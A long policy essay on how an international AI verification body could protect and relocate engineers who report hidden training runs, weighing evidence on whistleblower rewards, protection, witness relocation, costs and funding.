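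The model treats a 40% chance of prison as 40% of the harm of prison, but many people would not weigh the risk that way. Sussek, in a University of Chicago dissertation on corporate misconduct, describes employees as staying silent if they expect to lose more than they are "willing or able to bear". A mother of two may be unable to bear even a small risk of prison. Employees also often don't know that a reporting programme exists, so its promises have no effect on them.

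*G* is easy to overlook because it is unrelated to visas. In the 30 cases that Beri and Baker examined, somewhere between 40% and 80% of the whistleblowers doubted that anyone would act on their reports. A verification body that visibly follows up tips would therefore attract more whistleblowers, even if it offered no additional protection.

### Rewards under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act, an American law from 1863, lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Hospital employees can often use it because the government pays many medical bills, but most employees in other industries cannot. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) used this difference to test whether rewards lead more employees to report fraud. They read roughly 800 news articles about each of 216 alleged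 frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to work out who had first exposed it. Employees had exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries.

The gap remained when they controlled for how heavily each industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. But they had only 27 employee whistleblowers, so a few more or fewer cases would have changed the healthcare figure noticeably. Hospital billing clerks may also see fraud more easily than clerks elsewhere, and these controls would not account for that.

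*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) has a much larger sample and a better design. It uses records of 5,138 suits that whistleblowers filed under the same law between 1994 and 2012. During that time, three American appeals courts made rulings that raised the likely payout in their regions. In 2002, for example, one court decided that whistleblowers could recover more than the damages they had first claimed. The paper compares district courts bound by each ruling with courts elsewhere, before and after it.

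Courts bound by a ruling received 6.9% more suits. The Justice Department also spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit there, which suggests the extra suits were worth investigating. The number of suits in other regions did not fall, so people were probably not just moving their cases to the more generous courts.

The 6.9% increase is modest, but these rulings only improved a reward that was already large. The healthcare comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of having a reward at all. An AI verification body would begin with no reward, so the larger healthcare effect is more relevant to it, although the evidence for it is weaker.

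Dey and colleagues also followed up to 1,168 of the whistleblowers and compared them with colleagues of the same sex and similar age and position. Ten years after filing, the whistleblowers' income was still around 8% lower than their colleagues', a loss of roughly $6,000 a year. They could expect an average reward of about $140,000, enough to cover more than twenty years of such losses, but rewards were uneven because fewer than 30% of the suits ended in a settlement. The income figures are also crude, because Dey and colleagues estimated income from the neighbourhood where each person lived. Somebody who lost a job but kept the house would appear to have lost no income.

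A reward of $140,000 would be less than four months' pay for a senior engineer at a frontier AI company. The American law allows much larger rewards, and in three settled cases in Dyck and colleagues' sample they were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. But the money came from the companies that had cheated. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a similar share of any fine, perhaps 10% to 30%. That could work when a company breaks its own country's law. If Irena's government ordered the violation, it would be unlikely to pay a fine that the body could share with her, so members would have to finance rewards themselves.

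### Protection that employees could count on

The best test of protection alone comes from unemployment insurance. Some American states have sharply increased the benefits they pay to people who lose their jobs, which makes dismissal less costly for anyone thinking of reporting an employer. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees then filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the additional complaints can't all have been baseless. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely. The model predicts this, because protection should matter little to people who don't expect retaliation.

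Laws against retaliation have had more mixed results. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that this protection had any effect, though their data ended only about two years after the law passed.

Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, reached a more favourable conclusion about older rules. American employers can normally dismiss people without giving a reason, but many states made an exception for workers who blow the whistle or claim compensation for an injury. Injuries fell substantially in states that adopted it. They estimate that the exception accounts for 14% of the national decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. In an earlier version of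 the paper (2022), they reported that laws passed by state legislatures also improved safety, but only if employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them.

Credibility would explain much of this pattern. Workers receive unemployment benefit however their employer behaves, but a ban on retaliation depends on the employer's fear of punishment, so a ban with weak penalties leaves *k* close to zero. The draft AI treaty's ban would be weak if the home state could veto any finding against itself. A residence permit already stamped in Irena's passport would work more like unemployment benefit, since her own government could not take it away.

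Johnson and colleagues measured injuries rather than reports. Their result matters for AI agreements because it suggests that employers behaved better when workers could speak safely. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee similarly estimate that the whistleblower provision of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made corporate financial fraud 12% to 22% less likely, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*. The provision created a reward programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but the Act also protected whistleblowers from retaliation, so the estimate does not separate the effects of the two.

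### The SEC's two busiest informants

Two people sent a very large share of the tips behind the rising totals that supporters of the SEC's whistleblower programme often cite. For fiscal 2024, the SEC counted more than 24,000 tips, over 14,000 of them from these two. Arnold & Porter (2024), an American law firm, noticed in the agency's report that the same pair had sent nearly 7,000 the year before. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes about 12,000 of that year's tips to two people.

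| Fiscal year | All whistleblower tips | From the two repeat filers | From everyone else | Rewards paid or ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about 11,400 | about $600 million |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | just under 11,000 | $255 million |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 | about $60 million |

The total number of tips rose by more than a third between 2023 and 2024, while the number from everyone else fell slightly. In 2025 the total barely changed, but the number from everyone else rose by more than a third. For fiscal 2026, National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) reports about 26,000 tips and $158 million awarded to 65 people, but the tip total is hard to interpret without a similar breakdown.

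Tips from other people therefore rose in the year that rewards fell by three quarters. This is weak evidence that money is unimportant, because the SEC usually pays years after a tip arrives and potential informants may long remember a famous award. Annual counts are a poor way to judge a programme, and they may become worse. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers say artificial intelligence is causing a surge of tips. If the surge comes partly from software that makes a plausible tip quick to write, an AI verification body should expect many such tips. It should count the tips that its inspectors confirmed and those that came from people with real access, instead of all the tips that arrived.

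### Whether protection also attracts false reports

Economists have tested this in the laboratory, where they know which reports are true. In *Whistleblower protection: Theory and experimental evidence* (2020), Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider had volunteers play employers, employees and prosecutors for money. Employees could report their employer whether or not the employer had broken the rules. Unproductive employees had a reason to lie, because a protected whistleblower was harder to dismiss.

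Protection that was easy to obtain produced more true reports and more false ones. The false reports then made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened deterrence. The researchers found that these problems were smaller under a stricter rule that protected employees only if the misconduct had really occurred.

This is a difficulty for an AI agreement because the draft treaty protects anyone who reports in good faith, which is closer to the lenient rule. But the strict rule would be worse for Irena. Her government could clear out the fourth site before inspectors arrived, and she would lose her protection because they found nothing. Basing residence on danger and proven access to the project would avoid most of these problems. A dishonest engineer could still pass that test, but few engineers have access, whereas every employee in the experiment could make a false claim.

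Field studies are more reassuring than the experiment. Dyck and colleagues found a smaller share of frivolous suits in healthcare, where employees could earn rewards, than in other industries. Dey and colleagues found that the share of suits ending in a settlement rose slightly after the rulings. The share of employees who reported internally first did not fall, although critics had expected larger rewards to tempt employees to bypass their managers. In both settings, however, someone who made a false claim could mostly expect a long lawsuit. Many people would value permanent residence in a rich country far more, so these results probably understate how many false claims a relocation programme would attract.

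### Whether money displaces conscience

A reward could discourage people who would have reported out of conscience, because payment makes them look greedy or makes the act feel like a transaction. Economists call this *crowding out*. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo tested for it in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), a laboratory experiment in which employees could report a manager whose lawbreaking benefited the firm and harmed the public. In some versions employees could earn a reward, and in some, other participants could express approval or disapproval of what the employees had done.

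Rewards made people considerably more likely to report and did not substantially weaken the influence of public judgement. Employees facing public judgement reported more when onlookers understood the harm that the lawbreaking caused, and less when onlookers did not. This may be a problem for AI insiders, because few people could say what harm comes from a training run above an agreed cap. A government could easily present Irena as someone who had damaged her country over a technicality.

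Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that whistleblowers can have both moral and financial motives. At least 87% of those in Beri and Baker's sample seem to have had moral reasons, while money played a part in 27% of cases, even though rewards were rarely available. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, a 2010 study by Kesselheim and colleagues, covered people who had sued under the False Claims Act and so stood to gain money. Beri and Baker report that the three leading motives in that study were integrity, justice and altruism. However, whistleblowers have an interest in describing their motives this way, and people whom a reward had put off would not appear in either study. The laboratory result is therefore stronger evidence against crowding out, although it involved only small sums.

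A modest reward would probably do little harm to insiders' motives, but it might damage their credibility, because the home state could say that the body had paid for an accusation. An allowance that only replaces lost income is easier to defend and would still make up for part of what insiders lose.

Publication bias may make all of these effects look larger than they are, because a study that finds rewards useless is harder to publish than one that finds they work. Beri and Baker also note that only a few empirical studies of whistleblowing exist. But some disappointing results were published, including the failure to find any effect of Sarbanes-Oxley, and the studies agree on direction despite using very different methods. Rewards and credible protection probably increase reporting, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

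### Relocated mafia members in Italy

None of the American studies involved moving anyone to a new home. The nearest evidence on relocation comes from Italy, which set up a programme in 1991 for mafia members who testified against their organizations. The state could move them and their families to secret addresses, pay them an allowance and give them new identities. *Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino, Piccolo and Rey, 2014) compared Italian data from before and after 1991 and concluded that the programme seems to have helped prosecutors and deterred crime, and that its effect depended on how efficient the courts were.

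This is hard to attribute to relocation, because that year Italy also began offering much shorter sentences to mafia members who cooperated. Someone facing life in prison could receive twelve to twenty years instead. In the model's terms, relocation reduces the uncovered loss, and a shorter sentence is a reward, in this case a very large one. A before-and-after comparison measures the two together, along with the effects of other changes. In 1992 the mafia murdered the judges Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, and the state responded with harsher prison conditions and soldiers on the streets of Sicily.

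Comparing former criminals with innocent witnesses is a rough way to separate the effect of protection from that of leniency. A shopkeeper who saw a murder can also receive protection and a new home, but has no sentence to reduce. In the mid-2010s Italy was protecting more than a thousand former criminals and fewer than a hundred innocent witnesses. This suggests that shorter sentences were a large part of why the criminals came forward, but it cannot prove it, because mafia members also know far more about mafia crimes and prosecutors try harder to persuade them.

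Irena, like the shopkeeper, has no sentence to reduce, because she has committed no crime that her government would admit to. An engineer who had knowingly helped to hide the run might respond more like a mafia member if a host state promised not to prosecute or extradite him. For most AI insiders, though, the Italian results are probably an upper limit on what relocation alone would achieve.

Italy also shows that the people left behind can become targets. Santino Di Matteo, a Sicilian mafia member, began cooperating in 1993. That November, the mafia kidnapped his twelve-year-old son Giuseppe to make Di Matteo withdraw his testimony, held the boy for more than two years and then killed him.

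### Insiders who face a hostile state

American employees mainly risk income and careers, which money can largely replace. Irena would also lose her mother, her friends and the country she grew up in. Relocation can't replace those, so *C* is smaller for her than for someone whose employer is the only threat.

In the earlier example, relocation made up for 70 of the 100 that Irena would lose if identified. Suppose it would make up for only 30 because she is close to her mother, who refuses to leave. Even if Irena trusted the promise completely, her expected loss would be 40% of 70, or 28, and she would stay silent. Halving the chance of identification would reduce her expected loss to 14, and she would report. Secrecy also protects her mother, because a government that has not identified Irena has no reason to question her mother. A body with a limited budget should therefore spend first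 on safe contact and careful inspections. It still needs relocation because secrecy sometimes fails and some people will not risk reporting without it.

The American results may also not carry over because a state can respond to a protection programme. An employer cannot stop its staff from claiming unemployment benefit, but a government that learned of a relocation scheme for AI engineers could tighten its exit controls, hold back relatives' passports, or staff the secret project with people who have large families at home. For a similar reason, Baker and colleagues are unsure how well whistleblower programmes would work against a small, loyal team.

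The chance that someone reports depends heavily on how many people could. Eleven people can see the full schedule of Irena's cluster. If each had a 5% chance of reporting and decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 43%. A relative increase of 6.9% in each person's chance, like the increase Dey and colleagues measured, would raise this only to about 45%. If credible protection doubled each person's chance to 10%, it would rise to 69%. Real colleagues don't decide independently, however. One may wait for another to take the risk, and a team chosen for loyalty may contain nobody willing to report.

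A government can respond by telling fewer people, but engineers who don't know what they are building make more mistakes, and a run that needs thousands of chips needs many people to maintain them. A believable offer of protection could therefore slow a secret project or discourage a government from starting one, even if no family ever used it. The falls in injuries and fraud in the United States make this plausible, but governments value strategic AI systems much more than most companies value lower factory costs.

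### What AI employees would do

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked AI employees whether protection or rewards would change their decision to report. Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for AI, and it was mainly theoretical. The thirty whistleblowers in their paper came from other industries.

A smaller sign is an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in June 2024. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not protect them, because these laws focus on illegal conduct and much of what worried them was legal. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, although they had already decided to speak and were in a country with working courts. In 2026, one of the dismissed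 OpenAI researchers described a fear of talking to auditors, which is consistent with this, but she was in dispute with the company at the time.

Researchers could fill much of this gap with a cheap survey. They could describe a hidden training run to a few hundred AI engineers in several countries and ask each whether they would report it. Each engineer would be randomly assigned a version of the case that offers a secure channel, a visa already issued, a promise of asylum, or a cash reward. Half of each group could also be told that a parent would have to stay behind. Engineers would overstate their willingness to report in an imagined case, but the differences between the groups would still help a verification body decide what to pay for. The researchers would have to collect the answers anonymously, and engineers in the countries where the results matter most might still be afraid to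 take part.

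## The three designs compared on cost, legal capacity and ways of failing

Nobody has run such a survey, but governments setting up a verification body would still have to decide who relocates families and who pays. Earlier cases suggest how each design would perform.

| | Own protection unit | Relocation agreements | Intelligence resettlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants status | Any state that agrees once the family asks; the Stepanovs have waited about ten years | The host state, on terms settled beforehand, as in the ICC's 24 agreements | The service's own government; the CIA Act gives residence on arrival |
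| Who vets | The body's staff, as the ICC's unit assesses threats | The body, then the host, which the ICC tells about a witness's crimes | The service; the BND kept American questioners from Curveball until 2004 |
| Who pays | The body and its supporters; the IOC spent about $400,000 on the Stepanovs | The host, or donors through a fund like the ICC's | The service, which gave Curveball a flat and an income |
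| Speed | Quick to leave, slow to settle; the Stepanovs moved seven times in a year | Weeks or months with terms in place; without them, Washington took nine weeks to promise Iraqi scientists asylum | Quick for people the service believes; the CIA took four years to clear Nosenko |
| Secrecy | As good as the body's records; an intruder opened Stepanova's WADA account | More officials know, but the ICC never names its hosts | Usually strong, although attackers found Skripal |
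| Independence of the evidence | Strong; UN inspectors questioned Hussein Kamel themselves | Strong, unless the host gains from the accusation, as Russia did with Snowden | Weak; Washington saw only summaries of Curveball's interviews |
| Most likely failure | No state offers lasting residence, as with the Stepanovs | A host refuses or changes policy, as Washington did on Afghan visas | The sponsor picks the most useful people, as prosecutors probably did with Rodchenkov |

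A protection unit and relocation agreements work best together. The unit could do almost everything for Irena, but it would need the agreements to give her somewhere to live and the papers to get there. If there were only agreements, nobody would meet her, judge the danger or answer her calls after the move. The choice is therefore between a unit backed by agreements and a national intelligence service.

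The intelligence service would cost the body less and would often be faster, but its evidence would be easier to dismiss. Independence seems to matter most when one state suspects another. Chennery and colleagues found 13 mechanisms for checking a suspected violation in 31 arms control agreements. International institutions run nine of these, but only about a fifth of all verification mechanisms. This suggests that states prefer an institution to a rival when someone has to investigate an accusation, though 13 is a small number and a treaty's wording is not evidence that its inspections worked.

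### What five families a year would cost

Few witness protection programmes publish their costs. Gerald Shur, who created the American programme, told Canadian parliamentarians that relocating a family cost $80,000 to $110,000, according to openparliament.ca (2007). American consumer prices have risen by about 60% since then, so that is roughly $130,000 to $175,000 today. A small unit might pay more, because the American programme has spread its overheads across about 19,000 people since 1971, according to the U.S. Marshals Service.

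Figures for living costs conflict. HowStuffWorks' *All About WITSEC, aka the Witness Protection Program* gives the average payment as $60,000 a year, while Mental Floss seems to give $60,000 as the total a participant receives. Neither is a strong source. A total of $60,000 is plausible for families who find work quickly, because the U.S. Department of Justice's *Subsistence Guidelines*, now archived, rule out payments to households that can support themselves.

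Canada's experience suggests that staff may cost far more than rent. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) spent C$18.4 million (roughly US$13 million) on the federal programme in the year to March 2025 and admitted six people, according to its *Annual report of the federal Witness Protection Program 2024-2025* (2025). Staff pay and benefits made up 73% of the spending. Direct expenses for witnesses made up less than 2%, although other police forces may have paid some of the witnesses' costs. Dividing the total by six would be misleading, because the staff also look after people admitted in earlier years, and the RCMP does not say how many.

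Suppose the verification body relocates five families a year and supports each for ten years, so it has fifty in its care from the tenth year on. Under the low assumptions, a family needs $60,000 in its first year and $10,000 a year after that for check-ups and emergencies. The unit has six staff at $150,000 each. Under the high assumptions, a family lives in an expensive city, never finds adequate work and needs $120,000 every year. The unit has 25 staff at $200,000 each.

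| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Moving one family | $130,000 | $175,000 |
| Supporting one family for ten years | $150,000 | $1.2 million |
| Staff, per year | $0.9 million | $5 million |
| Whole programme, first year | $1.9 million | $6.5 million |
| Whole programme, tenth year | $2.3 million | $11.9 million |
| Total over the first ten years | $20.8 million | $91.8 million |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the treaty banning those weapons, has an annual budget of €83 million, or $91 million (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The relocation programme would cost between 2.5% and 13% of that in its tenth year. Even under the high assumptions, ten years of relocation would cost about as much as one year of the OPCW.

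Neither estimate includes round-the-clock guards. Keeping one officer on duty at all times takes about five officers, so guarding one family could add $500,000 a year. The host state would normally provide the officers, but a poor host might ask the body to pay.

### Dues, donations and money paid in advance

An organization like the OPCW could afford a programme of this size, but it would have to keep paying for years after a family moves. If the body stopped admitting people after ten years, it would still owe between $2.3 million and $27 million in support to the families already in its care, plus the cost of staff to look after them.

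The most obvious source of funding is *assessed dues*, which every member must pay. OPCW members pay according to the UN scale of assessments, adjusted for differences in membership (OPCW, 2025). The United States owed €17 million for 2026 and had paid only a fifth by October, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). By 23 November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its budget and had used up its €8 million reserve. Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, announced that operations would pause in December.

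No single member can veto the OPCW's budget, because approval needs only a two-thirds majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. But the majority cannot make a member pay, and a large contributor can stop paying without being hostile to the agency. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes reported limits on US funding for two agencies that the State Department had described as advancing American security. If dues financed relocation, losing a quarter of the money would mean a shortfall of about $3 million a year under the high assumptions, enough to support 25 families.

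Voluntary donations can arrive faster, and donors usually restrict them to one purpose. Germany gave the OPCW €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 in November 2026, but neither gift could fill the gap in the general budget, according to Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026). That restriction would help relocated families, because a body short of money could not spend donations for their rent on inspections. It would not protect them completely, because the OPCW's pause also covered activities that donations partly funded, including deployments to Syria. A relocation fund should pay for its own staff, since a donation for rent is little use if the person who sends the rent has no salary.

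An endowment could pay for the programme indefinitely from investment income. At a return of 3% a year after inflation, it would need about $77 million under the low assumptions and nearly $400 million under the high ones. Governments are unlikely to give that much to a programme that may help five families a year.

A *prepaid fund* is much cheaper. Before moving a family, the body would set aside the full cost of the move and ten years of support, which comes to $280,000 or about $1.4 million. If contributors stopped paying, it would have to stop accepting new families but could keep its promises to those already accepted. A starting fund to cover ten families and two staff for ten years would need roughly $6 million to $18 million.

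The fund's rules would matter as much as its size. UN Secretary-General António Guterres partly blamed the UN's financial crisis on a rule that makes it return unspent money to members, according to Reuters' *Guterres warns of UN’s ‘imminent financial collapse’* (2026). Such a rule would empty a prepaid fund. The OPCW's members avoided this problem in 2025 by creating a special fund for the Syria mission that carries its balance forward (OPCW, 2025). But they can close that fund, and the remaining money would normally go back to them. An AI agreement should forbid members to close the relocation fund while any family depends on it.

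None of these sources is safe from a freeze like the American sanctions on the ICC, and a prepaid fund may be the easiest target because the money is already in a bank. Paying host states in advance would limit the damage. Donors could also pay a host directly if the body's accounts were frozen, but they would then learn where the family lived.

### Combining a small unit with several hosts

The most promising design combines the body's own unit with relocation agreements and a prepaid fund. The unit's staff of about six would handle contact, threat assessment and later support. Several host states would promise places before anyone reported. Intelligence services could warn of threats or help with a difficult exit, but would not decide who qualified for relocation.

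Suppose five host states each offer two places a year, which gives ten places for five families. If each state refused a given family 30% of the time, independently of the others, all five would refuse about one family in 400. Real refusals would not be independent, because one threat from a large trading partner could make all five states refuse at once. The body should therefore choose hosts that depend on different powers for trade and defence, even if some cost more.

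Governments that have supported AI verification are the obvious ones to ask. In September 2026, 22 political leaders called on UN members to explore an institution that could set AI standards and enable verification, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They included the leaders of Finland, Norway, Canada, Singapore and Kenya, but not those of the United States or China. None of the 22 has promised to accept an engineer whom Beijing or Washington wants back, which is much harder than supporting verification in a statement. Canada at least has a suitable programme, which already accepts referrals from international criminal courts, though its law might need changing to include an AI inspectorate.

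Protection decisions should also be separate from inspection decisions. Canada keeps investigators out of admission decisions, but the RCMP still considers how valuable a witness's information is, which the AI unit should not do. Inspectors would receive Irena's information without her name or location, and the unit would have no say in where they inspected. An outside reviewer could settle disputes about protection. Some false insiders would still pass vetting, so relocating someone must not count as endorsing their story.

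The unit would also need something to offer people who will not move. Of the 16 people the Canadian programme assessed in 2024–25, ten turned down every form of protection. Some people don't want to relocate and others don't want police protection. The body might pay for a lawyer, a safer flat in the same country or a period of leave abroad. These cost less than relocation but offer little protection from a government determined to punish someone.

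### Irena's family under this design

Irena describes the fourth site during one of the routine private interviews that all her colleagues also have. This step fails if her government puts an official in the room or chooses who is interviewed. It also fails if she does not believe the interviewer can keep her name secret.

The unit checks that she had access to the schedule and sends the inspectors a description of the site. The inspectors would like to visit other places first to disguise the source, but evidence can disappear while they wait. In August 2025, weapons experts from the fallen Assad government told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo. Inspectors postponed their visit because the area was unsafe and advised the new Syrian authorities to keep the cylinders where they were. When the inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian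 officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

Syria's new government was cooperating and promised an investigation, so this may have been a mistake. Irena's ministry could do the same deliberately, and much faster. The inspectors might therefore have to choose between protecting her and catching the violation. They should probably visit the fourth site within days if the unit can get the family out first, and wait longer if it cannot.

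If nobody identifies Irena, she stays at home and the prepaid fund spends nothing. If the ministry begins to suspect her, the unit asks two hosts to confirm places and sets aside money for the family. Getting the family out of the country is still the weakest point, because no fund or agreement can get four people past a border guard with orders to stop them. An intelligence service might help, but if the ministry caught the family with intelligence officers, Irena would probably face a spying charge as well.

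Suppose all four reach the state where the body has its headquarters. They receive a temporary permit, and the first host admits them three months later. A new government in the first host state could cancel their residence, so the second host has to remain committed. The fund might also run short if Irena could not find work and the family needed guards. Her mother is still at home, and the body can do almost nothing for her if the police begin to visit. The payments end after ten years, even though the family may still be in danger.

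### The case against relocating anyone

Blix's objection to becoming a "defection agency" applies even to a well-designed unit. States give inspectors access partly because they trust them with their secrets. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes strict confidentiality as essential because the organization's verification is so intrusive. An AI company might reasonably fear that inspectors would use private interviews to lure away engineers who knew its methods. It could then train staff to say as little as possible or send only people who knew very little to interviews.

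If relocating insiders made companies slightly less open in every inspection, it could harm far more inspections than it helped. The OPCW approved 210 industry inspections for 2026. If an AI inspectorate did similar work, a few extra tips might not make up for the lost openness. Nobody can calculate whether they would, because no inspectorate has run a relocation programme.

Relocation would also make accusations of espionage more believable. A government that discovered an escape route could expel inspectors, arrest local staff and charge the insider with treason instead of breach of confidence. It might also accuse colleagues who had never reported anything. Even a complying state would have a respectable reason to restrict visits, because the body would be helping people with valuable technical knowledge settle abroad.

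The most serious objection is that the body cannot enforce its promises. A host country can refuse to admit someone, a parliament can change the law and a bank can block a payment. An engineer might speak only because of the promise, then lose everything when it failed. Because it made the promise, the body would share responsibility for that loss. Governments could reduce this risk by making binding commitments to take people in and by paying in advance, but if they refused to do either, the body should not offer relocation.

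### Anonymous reporting as an alternative

The body could instead run only an anonymous channel. Irena would send her information through an encrypted mailbox and receive a case number, which would let staff ask her questions without learning her name. Four staff at $150,000 each would cost $600,000 a year, about a quarter of the low estimate for relocation. No host state would risk a dispute, and no one could hope to get a visa by inventing claims. Irena's family, including her mother, could stay together.

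Anonymous information can be enough when inspectors can check it independently. Irena could give the location of the fourth site and the hours when the data centres exchange updates, and the body could compare these with electricity records. Her name would add little if the records matched. But the body must have the power to follow up. The OPCW told its members in March 2026 that it had no authority to act on its own initiative over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan, so it might not have been able to act on even a detailed tip without a request from a member state.

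A channel without names also makes vetting harder. Staff could test what an informant knows but could not check her career or ask former colleagues about her. They might not notice that three messages came from one person, or that a government had sent all of them. Irena's anonymity would also be hard to maintain, because only eleven people can see the full schedule. If the ministry worked out who she was, an anonymous channel could do nothing more to protect her.

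Most insiders should therefore report anonymously, and the body should keep relocation for those whom a government has identified or is close to identifying. Inspectors should never offer relocation in interviews. The body could publish the rules so that engineers know the option exists, and leave applications to a unit in a separate building or even to a separate foundation run by the host states. A foundation would help the inspectorate rebut charges that it recruits defectors, although a hostile government might ignore the distinction. But the inspectorate would have to tell the foundation quickly when an inspection was about to expose someone, and any message between the two organizations could leak.
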